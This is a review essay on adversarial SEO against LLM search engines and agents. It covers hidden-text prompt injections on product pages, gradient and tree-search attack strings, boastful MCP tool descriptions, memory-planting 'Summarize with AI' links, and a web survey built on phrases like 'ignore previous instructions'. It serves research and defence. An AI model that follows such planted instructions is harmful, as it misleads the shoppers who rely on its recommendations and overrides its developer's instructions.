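# Adversarial search engine optimization: manipulating AI search to promote products

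## What is adversarial SEO, and how does it differ from ordinary optimization?

Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing a web page so that a search engine ranks it higher. Search engines recommend some methods, such as using descriptive web addresses and adding text labels to images. They prohibit others, known as "black-hat" SEO, such as stuffing a page with keywords or setting up farms of sites that exist to link to it.

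Adversarial SEO applies black-hat methods to search engines that use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These engines retrieve web pages or product listings for a query, and the LLM writes an answer or a recommendation from them. Marketers call any effort to do well in such answers generative engine optimization (GEO), whether the methods are honest or dishonest. For the adversarial part, *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) introduced the term "preference manipulation attack", which means text that a third party crafts so that a model picks that party's product, page or tool over its competitors. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a recent case in which a researcher made up a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

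### One query, step by step

Suppose a shopper types "Find the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment", a sample request from OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025). The system first turns the request into search queries, often several at once, which Google calls "query fan-out". One query might look for noise ratings and another for lightweight models.

A search engine then returns a ranked set of pages, and software copies text from them into the model's context, which is the text it works from when it writes. Some systems copy whole pages and others only short snippets. According to Microsoft, the model's input in Copilot in Bing consists of the user's prompt, the recent conversation, a "metaprompt" (the developer's standing instructions) and the top search results. The model writes its recommendation from its context, usually with links.

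Shopping assistants take in sellers' words through both search results and product data. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists prices and product descriptions from outside providers among the factors that determine which products ChatGPT shows. ChatGPT may also use such information to attach labels such as "Budget-friendly", and OpenAI does not verify the reviews and ratings. So a manufacturer's claim about how quiet its vacuum is can end up in the same context as the shopper's request and the developer's rules.

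An LLM can't reliably separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the text to the database in a form that it can never execute. LLMs have no equivalent defence. Developers can mark outside text as data or train a model to prioritize their own instructions, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

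The post illustrates the problem with a recruiter's LLM that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for placing instructions in content that a model processes as data, in the hope that the model follows them. The risk is greater when the model is an agent that can act on what it reads. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) points out that malicious content can then steer which pages the agent visits and which tools it selects, as well as bias its answers.

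### What the attacker controls

In the threat model of Nestaas and colleagues, the attacker owns a web page or a plugin (an outside tool that the model can call, say to book a flight) and can write anything in its text or documentation. The attacker has no control over the user's request, the developer's instructions, the model or competitors' pages. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ranking manipulation, turns the same limits into a rule. Given a query and a list of items with descriptions, a method may change the description of only one target item, and it succeeds if that item moves up.

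Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, and nearly any real seller is in this position with ChatGPT or Bing. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute which characters to add, as Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju did in 2024 with their "strategic text sequences".

Classical SEO helps a seller raise its own page in the rankings. When a language model reads the seller's text, the seller can also push competitors down. For example, a page claiming that a rival's site is unsafe may lead the engine to ignore the rival.

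All of this requires the text to get into the model's context, a step that Nestaas and colleagues acknowledge they simplified. Their test pages ranked too low for an ordinary query to find, so in most of their search experiments they told the engine to look on their own domain. A real attacker would have to do ordinary SEO first.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious text in 11 standard document collections and found that natural queries never retrieved it. When they added a short prefix, tuned by repeatedly querying the model that measures similarity between texts, retrieval rose to nearly 100 percent. Their setup ranks documents by similarity alone, whereas a web search engine also weighs signals such as links from other sites, which are harder to fake with ten tokens of text. Google also requires that a page be indexed and eligible for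 its ordinary results before it can appear in the AI features. Retrieval is probably easier to achieve for product listings, because the platform takes in the seller's text by design. For example, Shopify merchants' product data flows into ChatGPT with no extra work on their part.

### The study that named GEO

The best-known measurements of the honest kind of optimization date from 2023–24. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, wanted to help website owners who were losing visitors to AI answers, and they needed a definition of visibility before they could improve it. In a list of links, visibility is simply rank. In a written answer, one source may support a single clause and another half the text. So they measured the share of the answer that rests on a source:

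visibility of a source = words in the sentences that cite it ÷ words in the whole answer

If several sources support one sentence, each is credited with an equal share of its words. A second version multiplies each sentence's word count by e^(−p/n), where p is the sentence's position and n is the number of sentences, so words in the first sentence count nearly three times as much as words in the last. A third measure, "subjective impression", uses GPT-3.5 to grade seven aspects of each citation, including its relevance and how likely a user is to click on it.

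Their query set, GEO-bench (unrelated to the benchmark of Nimase and colleagues), holds 10,000 queries from nine sources, including Bing and Google logs, a Reddit forum and essay questions from an Oxford college. About 80 percent of the queries ask for information and only 10 percent are transactional, so the study is mostly not about shopping. For each of the 1,000 test queries, the researchers took the top five Google results, picked one at random, had an LLM rewrite it in one of nine ways, and had GPT-3.5 answer the query from the five pages. With five sources, an equal share would be 20 percent. The scores below use the position-weighted measure.

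| Rewriting strategy | What it does to the page | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves it as it was | 19.3 | |
| Quotation Addition | Adds quotations from credible sources | 27.2 | +41% |
| Statistics Addition | Puts figures in place of qualitative remarks | 25.2 | +31% |
| Fluency Optimization | Smooths the prose | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite Sources | Adds references | 24.6 | +27% |
| Technical Terms | Adds technical vocabulary | 22.7 | +18% |
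| Easy-to-Understand | Simplifies the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Authoritative | Makes the tone more persuasive | 21.3 | +10% |
| Unique Words | Adds uncommon words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Keyword Stuffing | Repeats words from the query | 17.7 | −8% |

When the researchers optimized all five pages at once, Cite Sources raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked page by 115 percent but cut that of the first-ranked page by 30 percent. On Perplexity, a commercial LLM search engine, adding quotations raised the position-weighted score from 24.1 to 29.1, and adding statistics raised subjective impression from 24.7 to 33.9. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that keyword stuffing, an old SEO trick, does not work on these engines, but their Perplexity results are mixed. Stuffing lowered the word-based score but raised subjective impression from 24.7 to 28.1.

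*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same strategies on more than 1,900 queries, including ones about retail products, video games and books. It used a different measure, which was whether rewriting a page made the model cite it earlier. Mostly it did not. Out of 54 combinations of method and domain, three gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, all from methods that Puerto and colleagues had added themselves, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best rewrite moved a retail product up by 0.36 places on average, whereas putting the unmodified product first in the model's context moved it up by 2.77.

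Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures, which seems mostly right. A page can supply more of an answer's words without appearing any earlier in it, and coming first is what matters to someone selling a vacuum. They also argue that Aggarwal's position-weighted scores were already a hint of the failure, because they are lower than the plain word counts. This is less convincing, since the score for quotations drops only from 27.8 to 27.2, and the baseline drops too.

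Later work suggests that rewriting helps products, but only modestly in its simple form. In the test by Nimase and colleagues, the six strongest styles achieved between 0.079 and 0.125 of the largest possible climb, or about one place in a list of ten. *E-GEO* (2025), a testbed for online shopping, compared fifteen hand-written strategies with an automatic search for better rewriting instructions, and the automatic method did substantially better. The hand-picked styles of 2023 may not have been very good. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) notes that evaluations of GEO tend to assume that the rewritten page stays in the model's context, without testing whether a search engine would still retrieve it.

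An example in the 2023 study bears on where honest optimization stops. To illustrate Statistics Addition, Aggarwal and colleagues show a passage about robots and work that an LLM rewrote, adding "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" without giving a source. The page's visibility rose by 65.5 percent.

### Where optimization ends

Go back to the vacuum, and imagine three ways in which its maker could rewrite the product page:

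- **A clearer true description.** The old page said "whisper-quiet technology". The new one gives the noise level in decibels on each setting, the weight and the battery life, all correct.
- **An untrue claim worded to match the query.** The page now opens with "The quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment". Two competing models are quieter.
- **Hidden text addressed to the model.** In tiny white letters on a white background, the page tells any AI assistant to recommend only this vacuum and to keep quiet about the message.

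Hardly anyone would object to the clearer description, but the hidden text is clearly objectionable, even if the vacuum is the best on the market. Nestaas and colleagues put a similar message, in white size 1 type, on a page for a fictitious camera.

For Nestaas and colleagues, the difficulty lies in untrue claims. They start from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), in which Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models a controversial yes-or-no question and two paragraphs, one for each side, and recorded which paragraph the answer followed. Models often favoured text that overlapped closely with the question, and Nestaas and colleagues observed the same in their own tests. A user who asks for "the best and cheapest smartphone" is therefore likely to get a shop whose page claims to sell exactly that, even if the claim is false.

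Nestaas and colleagues give two reasons why it is not obvious whether an engine should treat such a page as an attack. Traditional SEO advice is to align a page with what people search for, and a rule against doing so would contradict it. Flagging the page might also require someone to determine whether its claim is true.

The argument that this is normal SEO practice is the weaker of the two. Search engines reward matching words, but that never justified lying. In a list of links, those words get the page in front of a shopper, who reads it and makes up her own mind, while in an LLM search engine they may also serve as the grounds for the recommendation. The possibility that the claim is true is a much harder problem. If the vacuum really were the quietest, the same sentence would be a good opening line, so a filter that looks only at the page cannot tell an honest seller from a dishonest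 one. It would also need noise measurements for the competing models. For a word like "best", it is not clear what measurement would be enough.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes four tests for legitimate optimization. Facts and qualifications must stay true; statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable; the page must inform the user and not issue hidden commands to the model; and the seller must disclose its commercial intent and not invent faults in competitors. By these tests, the untrue claim is clearly manipulation, and so is the robot statistic unless someone can produce a source for it. An engine can check only for hidden commands using the page alone. The other tests require outside facts, which it would have to gather for every claim on every page.

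Platforms have instead based their rules partly on purpose. In a guide announced in May, Google (2026) tells site owners that they don't need to write in any special way for AI search. It also says that making separate pages for every variation of a query violates its spam policy if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. According to Search Engine Journal, Bing's rewritten guidelines go further and extend their section on keyword stuffing to content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. But purpose is no easier to judge from a page than accuracy. Taken literally, Bing's wording would cover much of Aggarwal's table, including quotations and statistics added to win a larger share of the answer, even if they are all accurate.

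## How can a piece of text make a model choose a product or a tool?

A seller who ignores such rules still has to find words that will make the model choose their product. Some researchers have computed these words from a model's weights. Others had a second model guess and revise them, or wrote pushy text by hand, which worked surprisingly often.

### Strings computed from the weights

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama-2, a model whose weights Meta had published, a made-up catalogue of ten coffee machines. The prompt began with a developer's instruction to answer with a numbered list of recommendations. It then gave one line of data per machine, with details such as price, rating and capacity, and ended with a shopper's request for an affordable machine. The attacker could add a string of text to one machine's entry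 and change nothing else.

This string is the "strategic text sequence" (STS). To find a good one, Kumar and Lakkaraju needed to measure how close the model was to giving the seller's preferred answer, which starts with "1." and the name of the seller's machine. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of that opening is easy to compute. The loss is its negative logarithm:

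loss = −log P("1. [name of the target]" | prompt containing the string)

A string with a lower loss makes the answer's opening more likely. The loss covers the answer only up to the name, so the model writes the rest as usual.

They lowered the loss with greedy coordinate gradient search, a method that other researchers had devised for jailbreaks (texts that get a model past its safety training). The string starts as a row of asterisks. At each step, the program computes a gradient to estimate how replacing the token at each position would change the loss. It then picks a position at random and swaps in one of the tokens expected to lower the loss most. Because tokens are discrete, the gradient gives only a rough estimate, so the standard version of the method tries a batch of swaps and keeps the best. The finished string is a jumble of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to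 a person.

At first, Llama-2 almost never listed one target, the $199 ColdBrew Master, for a shopper on a budget. The product became the top recommendation within 100 steps of the search. A sample answer listed it as one of two "relatively inexpensive options", although the catalogue included a French press for $29.

This worked well as long as the machines always appeared in the same order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the catalogue in 200 test runs, the string raised ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40 percent of them and made no difference in nearly all the rest. They then randomly reshuffled the catalogue at each step of the search for a string. Strings found this way raised the product's rank much more often and hardly ever lowered it.

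Someone who wants a cheap coffee machine may not buy a $199 one, wherever it appears in the list. Another test therefore used QuickBrew Express, an $89 machine that usually came second. The search for a string that would move it to the top and keep it there took about 1,000 steps. When the catalogue was shuffled, a string optimized for one fixed order lowered the machine's rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the catalogue during the search again gave the seller an advantage.

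Sellers don't have the weights of ChatGPT or Bing, but Kumar and Lakkaraju point out that jailbreak strings computed on open models have also worked on GPT-4. However, jailbreaking is a different task, and Nestaas and colleagues note that the coffee-machine study did not test any production search engine.

### Tree search with queries alone

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, did without the weights. They adapted another jailbreaking method, "tree of attacks with pruning", in which an LLM writes the attack text and improves it by trial and error:

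1. The attacking model writes several candidate texts to put at the top of the seller's page.
2. The program inserts each text, asks the recommending model for advice twice, and scores the seller's product by where it appears. With eight products, the first one mentioned gets 8 points, the next gets 7, and a missing one gets 0.
3. The program discards all but the best texts. The attacking model sees how those did, reasons about what to improve and writes several new versions of each.

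The loop ends at a set depth, or earlier if a text's average score exceeds 7. A score that high means the product came first in one answer and first or second in the other.

Pfrommer and colleagues collected 1,147 product pages from manufacturers' websites. Their experiments covered 50 categories, such as tablets, with eight brands in each, and they tried to promote the product that normally did worst.

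| Recommending model | Average gain in points | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

Pfrommer and colleagues also tested what decides a ranking when no text is injected. They swapped products between pages, so that one tablet's page now praised a different tablet. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on the brand and model name and very little on the page. It is therefore surprising that injected text moved its lowest-ranked products up by five places on average. Pfrommer and colleagues suspect that training a model to follow instructions makes it sensitive to anything that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears in the context. That would explain how a model can largely ignore a seller's honest description but still follow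 an instruction the seller has hidden in the page.

To test a production system, the researchers used Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that can read web pages. They took the texts they had found with GPT-4 Turbo, repeated each one 15 times throughout a copy of the product's page, and put the pages on their own server under random addresses. They then gave Sonar the links. The texts still worked despite the change of model and Perplexity's own processing of web pages. But Sonar did not have to find the pages, and the researchers tried Perplexity's full search tool only in a few informal examples.

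### Hand-written injections on live search engines

Nestaas and colleagues tested attacks under more realistic conditions. They put 50 dummy pages about fictitious cameras, books and news on their own domain and tested them on Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The attack texts were simple, unoptimized injections of kinds already known from the literature.

In the main camera test, Bing had to choose among fictitious cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended a fictitious camera in 34.0 percent of cases without an attack, and in 59.4 percent when the camera's page contained an injection of a few lines. That is about the same rate as for the real cameras, which stayed at 57.9 percent with or without the attack. Between two fictitious cameras, however, the attack did reduce recommendations of the rival. Bing normally recommended both, but when one camera's page contained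 an injection, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other.

Bing's answer mentioned only the attacker's camera 36 percent of the time when the injected text echoed the user's phrase about the best camera, and 0 to 9 percent of the time when it didn't.

The queries pointed to the researchers' own domain and listed the products to compare. Nestaas and colleagues acknowledge that real shoppers don't write like that, but they offer two pieces of evidence that the attack does not depend on such queries. First, they hid a message in a footnote on their lab's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, saying that this page was the only reliable source about the lab. They then asked for information about the lab without mentioning GitHub. Whenever Perplexity read the page, it repeated the claim with all three models tested, and with two of them it almost never cited the lab's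 official site. Second, in half of their searches for popular topics, Bing Copilot read at least one page from outside Bing's top ten. A seller may therefore not need to reach the first page of results. However, the lab's GitHub page already ranked near the top in searches for the lab's name, which is much easier than ranking for "best camera".

Text on one page can also promote another page. In another test, the researchers invented a newspaper, the *Nachmittag Post*, and put a message on a different outlet's page claiming that only the *Post* was trustworthy. This external attack counted as a success if Bing cited no other outlet. It succeeded at most 25 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 percent for injections on the promoted page itself. The lower rate may reflect the harder goal, since the message had to exclude every competing outlet. When the external attack targeted a single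 news story, it worked about as well as an injection on the promoted page.

External attacks are harder to trace. In 80 percent of the successful ones, Bing did not mention the page that carried the message, so a company could plausibly deny involvement. On Bing, these attacks also worked best when the message was on the last page the model read, so a poor ranking may help the attacking page.

All of this dates from early 2024, and Microsoft has since added protections. The gains also shrink when several pages carry injections at once.

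### How an agent picks a tool

An agent that needs to check the weather or book a flight often has several suitable tools to choose from. It cannot see how they work. Its context contains each tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs, which the tool's developer usually writes. Once a user has installed a tool, its seller therefore doesn't need a search ranking to get text into the model's context.

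Nestaas and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 3 choose among news plugins, such as one for the BBC and one for CNN. Manipulating a plugin's description made it up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its competitors, and in some cases raised its share of selections from 0 to over 90 percent. Ordinary boasting about being the best news source had no such effect. The successful description accused the developers of all other plugins of serious crimes. The researchers conclude that exaggerated claims work without an explicit command to the model, but the example they print ends with such a command.

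Later studies found that a boastful description is often enough to make a model choose a tool. These studies mostly concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took test questions that required one tool, added a copy of the tool and edited only the copy's description. They ran every question with the tools in both orders because order alone has a large effect. When the two tools were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first in 80 percent of cases and the second in 14 percent.

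One added sentence, which called the tool the most effective for its purpose and told the model to use it whenever possible, made GPT-4.1 use the edited copy 7.5 times as often as the original. Combining this sentence with a longer description, an example and claims about OpenAI's trust in the tool and its number of users raised the ratio to 12. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, the single sentence alone resulted in a correct usage rate of 87 percent for the copy and zero for the original. These results probably differ from those for the news plugins because a BBC plugin and a CNN plugin differ in ways that matter to a user, whereas even a very small change in wording can determine which of two copies of the same tool a model uses.

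In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker's tool against five competitors with the same function, across eight kinds of MCP server and five models. When the tool's description began with a sentence of extravagant praise, the models chose it for every query in almost every setting. Because a user or a marketplace might notice such a sentence, the researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions in the style of advertisements, for example with invented praise from experts. Over several rounds, GPT-4o varied and combined the texts and kept the least suspicious ones, without testing whether a model would choose the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose it for 92 percent of queries on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 63 percent, but GPT-4o for only 22 percent.

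These averages are less reliable than they appear. Wang and colleagues compare them with 16.7 percent, the share each of six tools would get if all were equally likely to be chosen, but they assumed this baseline rather than measuring it. With only ten queries per server, the results for individual servers also often jump between 0 and 100 percent.

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, did use feedback. They chose ten tasks, such as weather forecasting, with five real services for each. An LLM rewrote one tool's name and description over ten rounds, and after each round it received data on how often the agent had picked the tool. The tool's share of selections rose from about 20 percent to 34 percent on Llama 3.1 and to 82 percent on DeepSeek. But a fixed sales pitch based on the one from Faghih and colleagues did better on five of the six models and reached 90 percent on Grok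 3 Mini. The tailored descriptions have a different advantage, because Sneh and colleagues told the LLM to keep them realistic enough to get past defences.

A developer can also influence a model's choice without praising the tool. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, on sets of tools that differed in one detail at a time. The names and layout of the input fields had the largest and most consistent effect. When two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field, the models chose a tool that used "recipient_id" over one that used "to" between 1 and 10 percent of the time. They chose a tool that used "receiver" 35 to 51 percent of the time, close to an even split. Li and colleagues think the models took "recipient_id" to mean an identifier rather than an email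 address.

This study covers ordinary design choices, and some of the models' preferences are sensible. When a request included a person to copy in and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool. Li and colleagues found that the models also tended to choose tools whose descriptions explained the inputs, much like the clearer vacuum page. The models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so they may choose more carefully in other settings. A dishonest developer could use the same preferences, and a filter that looks for boasts or commands would not flag a field called "to".

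### Fifteen methods under one test

Each of these studies used its own products, prompts and scores, so their numbers are hard to compare. In GEO-BENCH, Nimase and colleagues ran 15 methods under the same conditions. Their 83 lists of products and other items came from five datasets, and every item was the target once, which gave 729 targets. They used one ranking prompt throughout, shuffled each list into ten orders and took the target's median rank. From this they calculated:

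normalized rank gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1)

On a list of ten, multiplying the score by nine gives the number of places the target gained, so a climb from tenth to first scores 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the test.

| Method | What the attacker uses | Normalized rank gain | Places in a list of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Queries to the ranking model | 0.179 | 1.6 |
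| Best plain rewrite | Nothing from the ranking model | 0.125 | 1.1 |
| One persuasive addition, no feedback | Nothing from the ranking model | 0.053 | 0.5 |
| StealthRank | Weights | 0.031 | 0.3 |
| RAF | Weights | 0.026 | 0.2 |
| STS | Weights | 0.013 | 0.1 |

Much of the gap between this gain of 1.6 places and the larger gains reported by Pfrommer and colleagues comes from the scoring. They promoted only the worst product in each category, while the targets in GEO-BENCH include items that already rank first and can't rise. The average target in a list of ten starts at about 5.5, so a perfect attack would score only about 0.5. Tree search achieved over a third of that. On a shortened version of Pfrommer and colleagues' product pages, it scored 0.32, or nearly two thirds.

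Tree search's lead over the best rewrite is also uncertain, because it was not statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The score for STS is even less certain, because the published code produced valid strings for only 30 targets, all in one dataset, where tree search gained just 0.050.

The methods with the most access did worst, probably because they had been optimized for a different prompt. Nimase and colleagues let each gradient method optimize under its own prompt and then tested it under theirs, because a seller with a copy of the weights would still not know a platform's exact instructions. The effect of a meaningless string depends on the exact text around it and the exact answer it was meant to produce, while a persuasive sentence still means the same thing when the prompt changes. RAF's strings, for instance, are optimized for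 an answer that opens with a list in the data format JSON, which another prompt may never ask for. The coffee-machine strings had already shown this dependence on the surrounding text when a new product order was enough to make them unreliable. Product order can't explain the new failure, however, because all three gradient methods shuffled the products during their search.

Tree search had an advantage because its queries used the same prompt as the final test. Nimase and colleagues did not use that prompt with the gradient methods, so these might do much better for an attacker who has learned the platform's prompt.

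The results depended as much on how an attack was scored as on the attack itself. StealthRank published a script for scoring its attack, and with that script its texts gained 0.25 on average. Nimase and colleagues scored the same texts under the shared conditions and got 0.05. On the product catalogues that Kumar and Lakkaraju released, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03. The original script formatted Llama 3.1's input for the older Llama 2, and it also worded the query and listed the products differently. Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear which one inflated the result.

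The other three language models in the benchmark were Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini. The methods ranked in a similar order on all four models, but these models are small or, by late 2026, old, so the results are a poor guide to how much a large current model would be influenced. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence, with no method gaining more than 0.099, but in the test by Pfrommer and colleagues, the more capable GPT-4 Turbo was influenced more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

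## Who is doing this, and what happens when every seller does?

Nearly all the attackers so far have been researchers, but some have been journalists. In December 2024, the Guardian gave ChatGPT's search tool the address of a fake product page for a camera and asked whether the camera was worth buying. When the page contained hidden text instructing the model to be favourable, the answer was entirely positive, even if the page also showed bad reviews. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. He had made this up, and probably few other pages contradicted him, whereas a vacuum maker would have to compete with many real reviews.

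Both tests show that manipulation can work on a live product, but the evidence on whether sellers are doing it is patchier.

### Injections on ordinary web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports the largest search for real cases. The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They searched for these phrases in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That portion covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also used Censys and Shodan, which scan servers connected to the internet. Many of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The researchers reviewed the matches, partly in groups of similar pages, and confirmed 15,387 injections.

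Most of these injections were unrelated to selling. Nearly 8,900 were meant to disrupt the model, typically by telling it to output random numbers or other nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to keep scrapers away from personal data or copyrighted text, and 3,100 were meant to expose bots. (One injection can belong to several categories.) Only 1,521, on 139 hosts, were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. Of these, 1,040 promoted content or products, and they came from just 35 hosts.

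Even the figure of 1,521 overstates how common the practice was. One site put the same message on 540 pages, telling the model that the page was the authoritative source on its topic and to trust no other. Another 502 injections were instructions to give a positive review, and 48 promoted a job candidate, as the hidden line in the CV did.

On the other hand, the search could find only wording on the list, so it would miss a page that falsely calls its vacuum the quietest. It would also miss most injections in other languages, anything inside an image, and text that a site shows only to AI agents. The researchers therefore call their numbers a lower bound. They also report that 99 percent of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, and conclude that attackers prefer this to subtle persuasion. That doesn't follow, because a list built around phrases like "ignore previous instructions"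 will mostly turn up commands of that kind.

The researchers tested 100 different injections by asking 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, supplied in four formats. Small models given plain text followed the injections most often, 8 percent of the time. Plain text doesn't show which sentences were hidden from human readers. Closed-source models such as GPT followed the injections in 0.6 percent of all runs and pointed them out in 25 percent.

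These rates are weak evidence about shopping. The sample covered injections of every kind, and an order to print random numbers is much easier to recognize as out of place than a product promotion. A model summarizing one page also has no competing products to choose between.

### Links that plant a preference

Sellers can also try to influence an assistant's answers to future questions. Many assistants now have a memory that stores facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to add themselves to this memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites.

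Such a button is a link that opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Its visible purpose is to summarize the page, but the prompt also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the best place for some topic. One company's prompt contained a paragraph of marketing copy about its sales software. Because the assistant receives the text as if the user had typed it, training models to distrust instructions in web pages would not obviously help.

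Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Ready-made code for the buttons is freely available, and its makers advertise it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

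This is better evidence of commercial intent than the web search, because the prompts name the company that benefits, but it is weaker evidence of any effect. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in Copilot. It does not say how many users clicked a button or later received a different recommendation.

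### Reddit posts and scam shops

A company's praise for itself is more convincing when it seems to come from a customer. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy. The moderators said that companies selling them had been secretly flooding the forum with posts so that chatbots would pick them up.

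The moderators know their forum well, but they inferred the companies' motive, and they also blamed a surge of ordinary interest in peptides and heavy AI use. If they are right about the motive, the companies are attempting synthetic consensus, in which one party's posts look like the independent opinions of many people, and a search for suspicious phrases would not find it.

In November 2026, the company Podqi tested for a different problem, which is how often chatbots show shoppers risky sites. According to Landymore, Podqi asked three chatbots questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products and what their regional websites were. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 percent and Gemini in 4 percent. These sites impersonated real retailers, posed as ones that had closed, or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent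 recommended shopping there and only 9 percent warned against it.

That is bad for shoppers, but it doesn't show that the shops targeted the models. Fake shops are already built to fool people and appear in searches, so a chatbot may simply find them there. The problem was worse for smaller brands and questions about regional websites, perhaps because there are fewer genuine pages.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

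So far, then, there is evidence of dozens of companies and websites trying this, out of millions. Nestaas and colleagues argued that it would spread because sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. This means that two conditions hold:

1. Each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do.
2. When all of them attack, all are worse off than if none had.

The 2024 version of their paper said that the attacks lead to such a dilemma. The 2025 version says that they "can" lead to one, which fits the results better.

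Nestaas and colleagues tested this on search engines and with news plugins. In the plugin test, up to three plugins, each tied to a single source such as the BBC, could carry an attack, while a neutral plugin offered news from several sources. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral one. The researchers report that there was always a reason to add an attack to the other plugins, but that the model chose those plugins less often overall when several carried one, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

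Claude 3 Opus, by contrast, chose the neutral plugin by default, though a single attacker could override that default. When several plugins attacked, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none. A second attacker therefore wiped out the first one's gain and got little for itself. The single-source plugins also ended up roughly where they had started, so the second condition fails or nearly fails.

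The search tests used four competing listings, of which between zero and four carried an injection. Four numbers appear on the chart for each engine, with no definition. Going from no attackers to four takes exactly four steps, so the numbers most likely show how a listing's chance of being recommended changes when it joins the attackers. In percentage points, they are:

| Engine | No one else attacks | One other attacks | Two others attack | Three others attack |
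|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0 | +32 | +28 | −16 |
| Perplexity, default model | 0 | +26 | +41 | −5 |
| Perplexity with Mistral Large | +18 | +29 | +28 | −32 |
| Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus | −5 | +17 | −7 | −99 |

On this reading, the first condition fails on every engine because the last honest seller does better by staying honest, although Nestaas and colleagues write that sellers have an incentive to attack regardless of how many others do. A seller also gains nothing by attacking first, except with Mistral Large, but gains between 17 and 32 points by attacking second. This looks less like a dilemma that forces every seller to attack than a conflict that one seller has to start. The smallest differences, such as the two five-point ones, may be noise.

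The last column could instead compare four attackers with none. It would then support the second condition but would not show what the fourth seller should do. The zeros in the first column would still mean that a lone attacker had no advantage on Bing.

A likely reason for those zeros is that the engines often recommended several products at once. In the test with two fictitious cameras, Bing always recommended both when there was no attack, so an attack couldn't make it recommend either one more often. A seller benefits more from being the only recommendation, and attacks did help with that. When Perplexity recommended a single book, it was almost always one whose page carried an injection.

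The two conditions therefore seem to hold for different goals. If sellers want to be the only recommendation, they have a reason to attack, but they have little to lose when everyone does, because without attacks almost no book was recommended alone. If they want to be recommended at all, they do lose when everyone attacks. Nestaas and colleagues report that all parties did worse in that case than when no one attacked, and Claude often refused to recommend anything. But by that measure, the first attacker usually gains nothing. The study did not measure sales, which are what sellers care about.

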